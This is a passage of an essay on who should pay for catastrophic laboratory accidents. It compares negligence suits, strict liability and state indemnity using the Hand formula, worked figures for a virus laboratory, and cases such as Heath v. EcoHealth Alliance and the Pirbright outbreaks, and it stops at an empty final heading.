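# Negligence Lawsuits or Government Indemnity: Who Should Answer for Catastrophic Accidents in Scientific Research

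## Lawsuits and state indemnity as answers to dangerous research

Some scientific research carries a small chance of enormous harm to outsiders who never agreed to it. In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long Island, started up a particle accelerator called the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) after a safety review. According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), one model in that review allowed a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 that the machine would destroy the Earth. The figure was an upper bound rather than an estimate. In their revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), the reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lowered the bound tenfold and held that physics firmly excluded the disaster.

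If the Earth were destroyed, nobody would be left to answer for such a choice. But a virus that escaped from a laboratory and killed ten thousand people would leave survivors, bills and working courts. One way to pay the bills is to let the injured sue careless researchers. Another is for the state to promise, before anything goes wrong, that it will pay, and to attach conditions to the promise. Lawyers call this an indemnity, which means a promise to pay what someone else owes for harm.

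### What the injured have to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. The victim brings the case, so no prosecutor or ministry has to act. Most claims over accidents rest on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care towards someone who was owed it.

Suppose a laboratory worker skips a filter check, a virus escapes, and a shopkeeper two miles away falls ill. To win a negligence claim, she must prove four things. The first is that the laboratory owed her a duty of care. In American law, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a company or person owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The second is breach, meaning that skipping the check fell below reasonable care, which courts assess using precedent and expert scientific opinion. The third is causation,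 meaning that her infection came from this laboratory and that a proper check would have prevented it. The fourth is damage, meaning an actual loss, so someone who ran the same risk but stayed healthy generally gets nothing.

A claim can fail on any one of these even when the rest look easy. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, an infection of livestock, broke out at Pirbright in England because of badly maintained drains. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) report in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not demonstrate negligence by any specific party. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food.

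Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm an activity causes however careful he was, so the injured person doesn't have to prove a breach of duty. Johnson traces the modern form to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the 1868 English case that held that a man who gathers on his land something likely to do damage if it escapes "does so at his peril". Courts reserve the rule for a short list of unusually dangerous activities, and for most other accidents the injured person must show fault.

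### What lawsuits are for

Making injurers pay is meant to compensate the people they hurt and to deter accidents. Someone who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. In *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, Beider and Elliott (2003), economists at the US Congressional Budget Office, estimated that victims who file claims receive about 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the tort system, while the other 54 cents go to lawyers' fees and insurance expenses. The comparable overhead in the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines was 15 percent. Beider and Elliott concluded that any justification for tort must rest on deterrence or fairness.

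The evidence for deterrence is thin, though. The best study Beider and Elliott could find compared the 46 American states that allow punitive damages (extra sums meant to punish) with the four that do not, and found no sign that the 46 had fewer environmental or safety torts. Because only four states lack punitive damages, this result may reflect limited data rather than an absence of deterrence. The evidence on laboratories is even thinner. In *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, written for the research organisation RAND, Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026) describe existing knowledge of whether liability changes behaviour there as limited.

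The two aims can also call for different sums of money. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, point out that no payment compensates a person for being killed. Replacing lost earnings and medical costs makes sense as insurance for the family. But preventing one expected death is worth about $9 million, judging by decisions people make in other domains, and a court that awards only lost earnings will usually charge the injurer less. For deaths on a large scale, the paper therefore emphasizes prevention. This matters for research accidents because they fall on outsiders who had no dealings with the laboratory and, unlike customers offered a dangerous product, could not refuse the risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call the large ones external catastrophes, to distinguish them from disasters such as climate change that a group brings on itself.

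### One laboratory, in numbers

Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the cost, or $10 million a year. A precaution such as a second containment system would cost $3 million a year and halve the chance. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year, leaving society $2 million a year better off.

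In almost every year the accident costs nothing, and in the rare year when it happens it costs far more than this average. Over a working life of fifty years, the chance of even one accident is about 1 in 200. A director who skips the precaution will very probably retire without an accident, having saved the cost of the precaution every year.

If the laboratory expects to pay the full cost of any accident, it will buy the precaution out of self-interest, because spending $3 million cuts its expected bill by $5 million. In general, Beider and Elliott write, potential injurers have the right incentive when they expect to pay one more dollar for each additional dollar of injury they cause. This condition is hard to meet because few laboratories could find $100 billion, and one that cannot pay is judgment-proof, so the threat of damages beyond its assets does not fully deter it. The incentive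 also weakens when leaks are hard to trace. If victims could trace a leak to its source only one time in five, expected damages would drop to $2 million and the precaution would save the laboratory just $1 million, less than the $3 million it costs.

The precaution concerns the laboratory's care level, which is how carefully it does its work. The laboratory also chooses an activity level, which is how much of the work it does, if any. Suppose it installs the second system. Under strict liability, it still faces $5 million a year in expected damages and will continue only if the research is worth that much to it. Under negligence, it owes nothing if a court would accept that the precaution was enough to meet the standard of reasonable care. Strangers then bear the remaining $5 million of risk, and the laboratory has no financial reason to do less of the work.

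The case for strict liability is weaker when much of the benefit from research goes to outsiders. Suppose a laboratory earns $4 million a year after paying for the precaution, while patients, other scientists and the public gain $50 million. Economists call the $50 million an external benefit because it goes to people who neither pay for the research nor carry it out. A strictly liable laboratory expecting to pay $5 million a year in damages would close, and $54 million of annual benefit would be lost. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) gives negligence's greater sensitivity to external benefits as one reason to prefer it for developers of large AI models. The same argument applies to laboratories, provided the external benefits are large.

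### Indemnity and its neighbours

People often use "indemnity" loosely for any arrangement that protects researchers from financial ruin, but these arrangements have quite different effects on the people injured.

Under a liability insurance contract, the laboratory pays a premium and the insurer pays damages up to a limit. A state indemnity covers the same damages, but the state may charge nothing for it. An indemnity that covers only losses above what private insurance or an industry fund pays is a backstop. A liability cap limits by law what the responsible party must pay. Immunity bars the lawsuit. A no-fault compensation fund pays people who can show that the activity injured them, whether or not anyone was careless.

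| Arrangement | Who pays the injured | Who may sue | Who decides how much care is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim alone | The laboratory if at fault, as far as its assets go | Anyone injured | A court, after the accident |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Anyone injured | A court afterwards; the insurer beforehand, through its price and terms |
| State indemnity | The state, in the laboratory's place | Anyone injured | A court afterwards; the state beforehand, if it sets conditions |
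| Liability cap | The laboratory up to the ceiling; above it the injured bear the loss unless the state steps in | Anyone injured, for a limited sum | A court, after the accident |
| Immunity | Nobody, unless a separate fund exists | Nobody, within the scope of the rule | Regulators if there are any, otherwise the laboratory |
| No-fault fund | The fund, from taxes or an industry levy | Depends on the scheme; some bar lawsuits, others require a claim on the fund first | Regulators and funders; the fund does not examine care |

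A laboratory pays no damages under either immunity or indemnity, but the two differ for people harmed by an accident. Indemnity lets them sue a laboratory whose damages the state will cover, whereas immunity prevents them from suing it. Immunity can also be less secure than researchers would like. The PREP Act, the US law that shields makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments, depends on declarations by the health department. *Pandemic-related liability shields are saving lives*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complained that a new health secretary could end the protection at short notice.

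A liability cap limits the payment without reducing the danger, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes of nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposes nuclear-style rules for AI developers, answers the charge that caps encourage carelessness by noting that any defendant's wealth already limits what it can pay. The same proposal relies on channelling, a rule that places all liability for an accident on one party, such as the operator. Suppliers and designers then need no insurance of their own, and there is less to litigate.

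### Why indemnity need not replace the lawsuit

A state indemnity is a promise to pay what a laboratory owes, so a court usually still has to decide whether the laboratory was negligent before the state pays the judgment. Evidence of negligence, such as a skipped filter check, still becomes public. The indemnity lowers the amount the laboratory can expect to pay, and how much it does so depends on the terms.

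If the state indemnifies our laboratory for free and without conditions, the laboratory can expect to pay no damages whether or not it buys the second containment system. The system would cost $3 million and save the laboratory nothing. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If the state instead charges $10 million a year for the indemnity without the second system and $5 million with it, the laboratory will buy the system, just as it would if it were rich enough to pay for the accident itself. The state could also charge nothing but require the second system as a condition of cover. This works as long as officials know which precaution to require and check that it is running.

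State indemnity for research can either preserve most of what lawsuits are supposed to achieve or discard it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) aims to preserve it by proposing government insurance priced according to risk and treating clear liability as no less critical than the insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents in the United States, also combines operators' liability with compulsory insurance. Indemnity and lawsuits conflict only in extreme cases, where the state promises to pay and also bars lawsuits, or where it leaves the injured to sue a laboratory that has no money.

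### What sets research apart from ordinary industry

An insurer who covers delivery vans can draw on data from millions of past collisions. Catastrophes are so improbable, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser note, that society has little or no experience of any particular kind, and new technologies add to the problem. In place of such experience, the collider review based its figures on the Moon's survival through billions of years of natural particle collisions. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that this kind of reasoning gives an upper bound on the risk but does not show how far below that bound the true risk lies.

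That uncertainty is enough to reverse a decision. The $3 million precaution is worth buying only if the yearly chance of an accident is above roughly 1 in 17,000, and experts could easily disagree over a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. At the low end, the precaution would save an expected $500,000 a year, less than it costs, while at the high end it would save $50 million and leaving it out would be indefensible.

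Farquhar and colleagues are more hopeful about estimating risks than about estimating benefits. They point out that insurers already price the risks of terrorism and cyberattacks using poor data. When the US government commissioned a study of experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible, the consultants at Gryphon Scientific put numbers on the risk of an accident but described the benefits only in words. Scientists who rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus were criticized for promising vague future gains. They say the work later helped in managing the 2009 influenza pandemic, though nobody could have included that in a calculation beforehand. Such gains also spread far beyond the laboratory, which cannot charge for them as a factory charges for its goods. A court or an official deciding how much care to require is therefore likely to have a rough figure for the risks of research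 and almost nothing for its benefits.

Much research is funded by public grants. Farquhar and colleagues argue that research institutions already enjoy an implied state guarantee, because governments end up covering much of the damage when something escapes, as happened with Pirbright. The money comes from the budgets of disaster agencies, which have no say in which experiments go ahead, so the people who choose the experiments never see the cost. Farquhar and colleagues propose adding the price of the risk to each grant application. Our laboratory's application would then carry an extra $10 million a year, or $8 million with the second containment system included, and reviewers would judge whether the science was worth it.

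## What counts as reasonable care when the danger is remote and vast

If a virus escapes from our laboratory and the shopkeeper two miles away sues for negligence, the court will have to decide whether we failed to take reasonable care by working without the second containment system. The best-known attempt to turn that judgement into a calculation comes from a case about a sunken barge.

### The barge and the formula

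In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker and sank after the tanker's propeller broke a hole in its hull. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left the evening before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether his absence made the barge's owner negligent.

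Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on three quantities: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that tugs were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour, so somebody was likely to do the job badly sooner or later. But a bargee lives on his barge and must be able to go ashore sometimes. Hand concluded that it was fair to require a man aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

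Few precautions remove a risk completely, so Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, treats P as the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of harm. P × L is then the expected harm that the precaution prevents. Our laboratory's second containment system prevents $5 million of expected harm each year and costs $3 million, so leaving it out is negligent.

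The same calculation also shows where the duty stops. Suppose a third system would cost another $3 million a year and halve the remaining 1 in 20,000 annual chance of disaster. It would prevent only $2.5 million of expected harm a year, so the laboratory has taken reasonable care without it, even though its neighbours still face the remaining risk.

### Whose estimate the court accepts

All of this depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure. Suppose the true chance could be a hundred times lower or higher.

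| Yearly chance of an accident without the second system | Expected harm the system would prevent each year | Leaving out the $3 million system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $50,000 | Reasonable |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | Negligent |
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | Negligent by a wide margin |

The laboratory's expert will defend the top row and the shopkeeper's expert the bottom one. The laboratory's conduct is the same in all three rows, so the verdict depends on which expert the court believes.

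One solution is to average the estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose a judge thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the figure of 1 in 100 is right, and treats the risk as zero otherwise. The system still prevents $5 million of expected harm and is worth buying. When the possible loss is this large, a pessimistic estimate can account for most of the average even if it is probably wrong. But civil courts don't usually reason like this. They ask which account is more likely than not. A jury that finds the laboratory's expert slightly more believable may therefore adopt his number. Averaging also has a drawback, because an expert could make almost any laboratory look negligent by naming a high enough risk.

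The size of the loss is also uncertain. Catastrophes tend to have fat tails, which means, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser explain, that those that occur may include extreme outliers. The court must then decide which losses to count. At $9 million per death, ten thousand deaths come to $90 billion, close to the $100 billion in our example. If the court counted only lost earnings and medical bills, at perhaps $2 million a person, the loss would be $20 billion. The second system would then prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, and a court could call it reasonable to leave it out.

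People are also bad at judging small probabilities. Cooter and Ulen's textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* describes research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that most people assume an unlikely event will never happen, but exaggerate the chance of well-publicized disasters such as nuclear accidents. A laboratory director in an uneventful year may well treat the risk as zero, while a jury that has just heard about ten thousand deaths may greatly overestimate it.

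Unpredictable courts also weaken the incentive to take care. If the laboratory skips the second system, it will owe damages only for accidents that the system would have prevented. Those damages average $5 million a year if it is sure to lose in court, so spending $3 million on the system is worthwhile to the laboratory only if it thinks its chance of losing is above 60 percent. Weil makes the same calculation for a $900 precaution that prevents $1,000 of expected harm, which an injurer will buy only if the chance of losing is above 90 percent. Small errors by courts can have the opposite effect, because each extra bit of care makes a finding of negligence less likely, and injurers then spend more on care than it is worth. When experts disagree by a factor of ten thousand, too little care seems more likely than too much.

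### Custom, experts and guidelines

Most judges never see reliable figures for P and L, so they look at what other people in the same trade do. Hand himself left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard overnight, because the custom of the harbour might settle it. But he didn't think custom was always decisive. One precedent he reviewed was an 1843 decision against the owners of a schooner that broke adrift with nobody aboard, even though leaving ships empty was the custom in that port.

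The first experiment of its kind has no customary precautions, so lawyers have to argue about which existing work is comparable. A laboratory that alters an influenza virus could compare itself with laboratories that only store influenza or with those that handle much deadlier agents, and the usual precautions would be very different. Custom is also weaker evidence of reasonable care when the victims are strangers. Airline passengers who worry about safety can choose another airline, which gives airlines a reason to improve their habits. People outside the laboratory who are harmed by an accident there buy nothing from it and have no such influence over virologists.

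Expert testimony has a similar weakness. In a new field, the people who understand the equipment are often the ones who built it, or colleagues who hope to use it. They may be right, but the court has no accident record to check them against. Their knowledge also depends on how hard the laboratory has looked for problems. Fear of a lawsuit can discourage an organization from investigating its own risks because, as Ramakrishnan points out, its records may later help the people who sue it.

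Published safety rules can help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. Cooter and Ulen suggest that a court may do well to adopt a safety regulation as its standard of care, because regulators can build up technical knowledge of a specialized industry more easily than ordinary courts can. They add that a court may reasonably require more if it suspects that regulators set the standard low to protect a politically powerful business. Guidelines without the force of law carry less weight and are closer to evidence of good custom.

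The people who write guidelines also lack data on new experiments, and rules for handling known viruses may not cover an altered one. But a guideline can require a procedure, such as an independent review of the risks before work begins. A judge can check whether the review took place without deciding whether the chance of an accident was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. This makes the case much easier to try, but it also gives a laboratory that held every required review a good defence even if the reviewers were badly wrong.

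### The harm that reasonable care leaves behind

So far the question has been how carefully the laboratory works. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, asked what each rule does to the amount of work as well. In the simplest version of the model, the injurer and the victim are strangers, and only the injurer can affect the risk. The injurer chooses a level of care, x, and a level of activity, y. The benefit to the injurer, after paying for care, is a(x, y). Each unit of activity causes expected harm of l(x), which falls as care rises. Society's total gain is therefore

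W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability, the injurer receives the benefit of its activity and pays for all the harm, so its profit equals the net benefit to society, and it will choose the care and the level of activity that are best for society. Under negligence, an injurer that meets the required standard of care pays nothing for accidents. It therefore ignores the remaining harm to others when deciding how much of the activity to do, and expands until a further increase would bring it no benefit. Shavell concluded that for accidents between strangers, strict liability is the best rule, followed by negligence and then no liability.

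Both rules can produce the right level of care, and either would lead our laboratory to buy the second system. But the laboratory has to take the remaining $5 million of expected harm into account only under strict liability.

Suppose that after paying for the second system the laboratory gains $2 million a year from an experiment, and that patients and other scientists gain $1 million. The third system fails the Hand test, and so does every other precaution anyone can think of. The laboratory has taken reasonable care, yet the experiment produces $3 million of benefit and $5 million of expected harm a year, so society would be $2 million a year better off without it. The laboratory will continue the experiment under negligence but would stop under strict liability, because it would expect to pay $5 million a year in damages to earn $2 million.

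Courts could in principle include the amount of activity in the standard of care. Shavell thinks they leave it out because they would have to know too much. A judge would need to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or, in our case, how many virus experiments the world needs each year. As a partial remedy, courts could require more care than the Hand test does, which would make research less profitable and so discourage some of it. In the example above, if courts required the third system, which costs $3 million and prevents only $2.5 million of harm, the experiment would lose $1 million a year and the laboratory would give it up.

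Courts sometimes condemn an activity altogether. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman outside her home. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all, but he thought this risk extremely small and ruled for the club. Ramakrishnan also cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Trials have usually measured a drug's benefits, but a judge deciding whether a piece of basic research should have happened at all would have little to go on except the opinions of other scientists.

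The problem extends to anything else that courts find hard to examine. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability the firm might replace it, because it would have to pay for any accident. Under negligence it might keep the crane, knowing that victims would struggle to prove a clear need for a newer one. Weil adds the choice between a more and a less dangerous way of doing the same thing, such as driving a heavy SUV instead of a small car. A laboratory makes this kind of choice when it decides whether to study a live virus or a weakened strain that could be used to answer nearly the same question. The problem also affects safety research. In Shavell's 1980 analysis, a firm will spend too little on it if courts leave it out of the standard of care. Such underspending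 is serious for a new experiment, because safety research is the main way to get a better estimate of P.

Under the Hand test, a laboratory can even save money by dividing its work. Suppose the laboratory in our example moves half of its experiments to another site, so that each site has half the risk. A second containment system would still cost $3 million at either site but would prevent only $2.5 million of harm there, so the test would not require one at either. The laboratory saves $3 million, and its neighbours now face $10 million of expected harm instead of $5 million. Weil describes a similar case in which a factory keeps its output low to escape the duty to build a taller smokestack. Under strict liability, the laboratory would lose money by splitting, because it would owe $10 million in expected damages instead of paying $3 million for the system and $5 million for the remaining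 harm.

Shavell's result depends on the strong assumptions that lawsuits cost nothing, courts can recognize due care, injurers pay what they owe, and victims cannot affect the risk. When victims can reduce their own exposure, for instance by walking less along a dangerous road, no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. This problem is minor for laboratory accidents, since people nearby are not expected to move away. Shavell uses the same reasoning to explain why strict liability survives for unusually hazardous activities, whose victims are mostly going about their normal lives. American courts also require the activity to be uncommon, a condition he proposes abolishing in a later article.

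Another attraction of strict liability is that the court doesn't have to estimate obscure probabilities. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of a 1980 article by Mario Rizzo, reports his view that uncertainty and technological change make efficiency an impossible goal for tort law, and that strict liability is therefore preferable to negligence. The laboratory still has to estimate the probabilities, though. If it sincerely puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000,000, it will expect the second system to save it $50,000 and will not spend $3 million on that system, whatever the liability rule. Strict liability leaves the estimate to the people who know most about the experiment and will lose money if they are wrong, but who may also be the most inclined to optimism.

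### Who counts the benefits

The main objection to strict liability for research is the argument from external benefits. Ramakrishnan uses it to defend negligence for AI developers, and it applies to a laboratory as follows.

1. Under strict liability, a laboratory pays for all the harm that its research does to other people.
2. It receives only part of the benefit, because patients, other scientists and the public get the rest.
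3. It will go ahead only if its own gain is larger than the damages it expects to pay.
4. It will therefore give up some research that does more good than harm.
5. Under negligence, a court can count the benefits to everyone when it decides what was reasonable, and a laboratory that acted reasonably pays nothing.
6. Negligence therefore keeps alive some valuable research that strict liability would end.

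The steps up to the fourth are logically sound, but the facts they rely on vary. Few laboratories would pay for all the harm they caused, since leaks are hard to trace and the damage can exceed a laboratory's assets. Some laboratories are also paid for benefits they seem to give away. A public grant partly pays for knowledge that other people will use, so a laboratory with a generous grant may receive much of the value of its work.

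The claim about what courts can do under negligence is the weakest part of the argument. American courts have described an unreasonable risk as one that outweighs the social utility of the conduct, which allows them to count benefits to outsiders. But a court that looks only at precautions never considers whether the research was useful. A careful laboratory then owes no damages whether or not its research is valuable, so negligence protects valuable research only because it protects all careful research.

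The objection is stronger when it concerns a particular precaution. Suppose a slower way of working would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, but would cost the laboratory $1 million and patients $10 million by delaying new treatments. The change isn't worth making, because its total cost of $11 million exceeds the harm it would prevent. A strictly liable laboratory would make it anyway, paying $1 million to avoid $5 million in expected damages. A court that applied the Hand test and included the patients' losses in the burden B would not require it. Judges are used to deciding questions of care, though they would still need to estimate what the delay would cost patients.

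In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court said that if the reward from using a dangerous machine will not cover the damage it does, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This rule is sensible when the owner's reward is a fair measure of the machine's worth, but it fails for an experiment whose results mostly benefit people who never pay for them.

Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, gives a general account of when strict liability and negligence each apply. The choice depends on whether people expose each other to similar risks, and on how far an activity's benefits and risks fall on outsiders. Drivers endanger one another, but a shopkeeper endangered by a laboratory poses no comparable danger to it, and this favours strict liability. The benefits that research brings to outsiders favour negligence. Dangerous research often has both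 features, so the choice depends on their relative size. *The Domain of Torts* gives benefits an even larger role, arguing that the rules courts apply to an accident already depend on whether the benefit sought was private or public.

Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, replies that the state should subsidize an activity with large external benefits and keep strict liability. The laboratory would then pay for all the harm it caused and receive something closer to the full benefit. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could administer this for AI, because the uses of a general-purpose technology are too varied to predict. It would be easier for laboratory science, because funders already choose among individual experiments and could add money for expected damages to the grants they think worthwhile. But Ramakrishnan's other criticism, that a general subsidy doesn't change the incentive to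 choose a particular precaution, applies to laboratories too. Our laboratory would still adopt the slower way of working however large its grant.

### Two experiments with the same risk

The low-value experiment described above brings the laboratory $2 million a year and outsiders $1 million. A high-value experiment might also bring the laboratory $2 million but bring outsiders $50 million. Each has the second containment system and leaves $5 million of expected harm.

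| Rule | Low-value experiment | High-value experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the court looks only at precautions | Goes ahead, and society loses $2 million a year | Goes ahead, and society gains $47 million a year |
| Negligence, if the court also asks whether the experiment was worth running | Stops, provided the laboratory expects the court to value it correctly | Goes ahead on the same condition |
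| Strict liability alone | Stops | Stops, and society forgoes $47 million a year |
| Strict liability with a subsidy equal to the benefit to outsiders | Stops | Goes ahead |

Two of these rules, negligence and the subsidy, give the right answer for both experiments, but each requires somebody to put a value on the benefits to outsiders. A court would do this after an accident under negligence, while a funder would do it beforehand under the subsidy, with reviewers who know the field. The funder seems better placed, although reviewers may share the applicants' enthusiasm.

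If nobody can tell the two kinds of experiment apart, the choice is between allowing both and stopping both. On these figures, allowing both is better if more than about 1 in 25 experiments is of the high-value kind. Someone who believes that research often has large, unexpected benefits will probably think this condition is easy to meet, and will prefer negligence liability.

That conclusion also depends on the risk estimate. If the chance of an accident without the second system is 1 in 1,000,000, the remaining harm is only $50,000 a year. A strictly liable laboratory would still run either experiment, so society would lose nothing from strict liability. If the chance is 1 in 100, the remaining harm is $500 million a year, and neither experiment is worth running unless further precautions can reduce that harm enormously. A strictly liable laboratory that believed this figure and had the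 money to pay would stop. Under negligence, it could continue once it had installed every precaution a court would think worth the cost.

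## Whether victims of a laboratory accident can win in court

The Hand test helps a victim only if her case gets far enough for a court to consider how careful the laboratory was. In three New York cases, people who blamed research at a Chinese laboratory for the COVID-19 pandemic sued an organisation that had helped to fund it. Judges dismissed the claims before anyone had presented evidence about the virus's origin. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ended one of the three cases in *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025).

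### A widow's claim against a funder

Henry Hurst caught COVID-19 in 2021 and died on 11 October that year. Exactly two years later his widow, Susan Heath of Colorado, sued EcoHealth Alliance, a scientific non-profit in New York. EcoHealth had received grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, and between 2014 and 2019 it passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The institute's share for 2019 was a little over $76,000.

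Heath alleged that the institute was doing gain-of-function research, meaning work expected to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, and that the virus leaked in September 2019. She did not sue the institute. It is a Chinese state body, so suing it would have raised the separate problem of suing governments. She claimed EcoHealth was negligent because, when it funded the institute, it knew or should have known that the institute was doing such research, that the institute's laboratories had serious safety problems, and that EcoHealth had no oversight of them. She also claimed that EcoHealth was strictly liable because funding the work was an abnormally dangerous activity.

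Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed both claims on 19 December 2024. At that stage an American court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. EcoHealth had argued that Heath's account of the virus was implausible, that it owed her husband no duty, and that she could not show causation. Rochon dismissed the negligence claim for lack of a duty and did not rule on the other arguments against it, so her decision does not resolve the origin of COVID-19.

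A three-judge panel of the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 17 September 2025. It held that, in negligence, a funder without control over a laboratory owes no duty to the people a leak might harm. It also rejected the strict liability claim, citing the "common usage and value to the community" of biomedical research and the possibility of removing the risk through reasonable care.

The ruling has limited reach because it is a summary order, a short decision that sets no precedent, and because it concerned an organisation that funded research rather than the laboratory that did it. Heath had asked the appeal judges to refer the legal question to New York's highest court, but they refused. She then petitioned the US Supreme Court in case 25-740, but that court rarely takes up questions of state tort law, on which each state's highest court has the last word.

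### A duty owed to everybody

New York's courts define duty more narrowly than the general American rule, under which foreseeable risk is enough to create one. The Second Circuit doubted that Hurst's death was a foreseeable result of EcoHealth's grants, but said that foreseeability would make no difference, because in New York it only determines how far a duty extends once something else has created one. When a third party directly causes the harm, the duty usually comes from the defendant's control over that party or from a relationship with the victim like that between a railway and its passengers.

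To show that EcoHealth had been careless, Heath alleged that it neither supervised nor controlled the institute. The judges accepted this and concluded that EcoHealth was in no position to prevent a leak. This reasoning creates a problem for claimants, because their most damaging allegation against a funder, that it exercised no oversight, is also the funder's best defence. It also discourages oversight, since a funder that inspects its grantees' laboratories and can stop an experiment is more likely to owe a duty than one that only provides money.

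The other main reason was the number of possible claimants. In *McKinnis v. EcoHealth Alliance*, an earlier case that Judge Rochon followed, a state trial judge noted that more than 770 million people who had caught the virus would have an equal right to sue. He feared that liability would be unlimited and would discourage research that might prevent the next pandemic. Rochon also compared her case with *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to the relatives of people shot with their guns.

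The worry about unlimited claims is understandable, but denying a duty of care because of it would weaken deterrence where an accident could do the most harm. A laboratory that could infect the whole world might owe nobody anything, even though one that could infect a single village would owe its neighbours a duty. The likely damages are a good reason to limit what a defendant pays, perhaps with a cap and a state backstop, but a weaker reason to say that it had no obligation to be careful.

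*Baker v. Saint-Gobain* (2017), which Heath cited without success, may be a better guide for a laboratory that runs the experiment itself. Factories had discharged a chemical that got into the local drinking water, and a federal court in New York held that they owed the surrounding community a duty not to pollute that water. Rochon distinguished the case because those factories controlled the disposal of their own waste. Our laboratory likewise controls its own filters, so the shopkeeper two miles away could argue that she is in the same position as the people who drank the water, at least if the outbreak stays local. If it became a pandemic, the laboratory would reply that she is no different from anyone else on Earth, and some of the reasoning in *McKinnis* would support that reply.

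### The farmers and the auctioneers

English judges had considered who counts as a laboratory's neighbour decades earlier, in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966). The institute kept foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright for its experiments. Cattle in the area caught the disease, the authorities closed local cattle markets, and a firm of auctioneers lost the commission it would have earned there. The firm sued, alleging that the institute had let the virus escape.

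Mr Justice Widgery held that the institute owed a duty to people whose cattle might catch the disease, but not to the auctioneers, because they owned nothing the virus could damage. Their claim under *Rylands v. Fletcher* also failed because they had no interest in any land the virus could have reached. Widgery recognised that an outbreak would hurt almost every business in a farming district, including hauliers, dairymen and sellers of cattle feed. Unlike the New York judges, he said the scale of the consequences should not by itself deprive anyone of a right to sue.

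The auctioneers had suffered what lawyers call pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. In *Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a case about the 2007 escape from Pirbright, the High Court followed *Weller* and rejected claims from farmers whose animals had never caught the disease but who could not move or sell them while restrictions were in force. Owners of infected animals had a stronger legal claim, and the state had in any case paid for the animals it slaughtered.

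Part of the justification is practical. A virus can infect only so many cattle, but lost business spreads from the farmer to the haulier to the garage that services the haulier's lorry, with no obvious stopping point. Economists add that one firm's lost business is often another's gain. If a market closes and farmers sell at one thirty miles away, the second auctioneer earns what the first loses, so making the laboratory compensate the first would overstate the harm. This argument is weaker when an outbreak stops the movement of livestock across the country, because then nobody gains the lost business.

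The rule can remove most of the incentive to take care. Suppose a livestock laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an escape that would kill $100 million worth of other people's animals and cost farmers and traders another $900 million in sales that no one else would pick up. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A $3 million precaution that halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by $5 million, but it would save the laboratory only $500,000 in expected damages, because the laboratory doesn't pay for the lost sales.

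Deaths and illnesses from a human virus are physical harm, so the *Weller* rule would not stop the shopkeeper suing over her own infection, though it would bar claims by the theatre that closed and the airline that cancelled its flights. The shopkeeper would have to rely on negligence, because English courts treat *Rylands* as a protection for land, and in a 2003 case the House of Lords took the view that it does not cover personal injury.

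### Tracing an infection back to the laboratory

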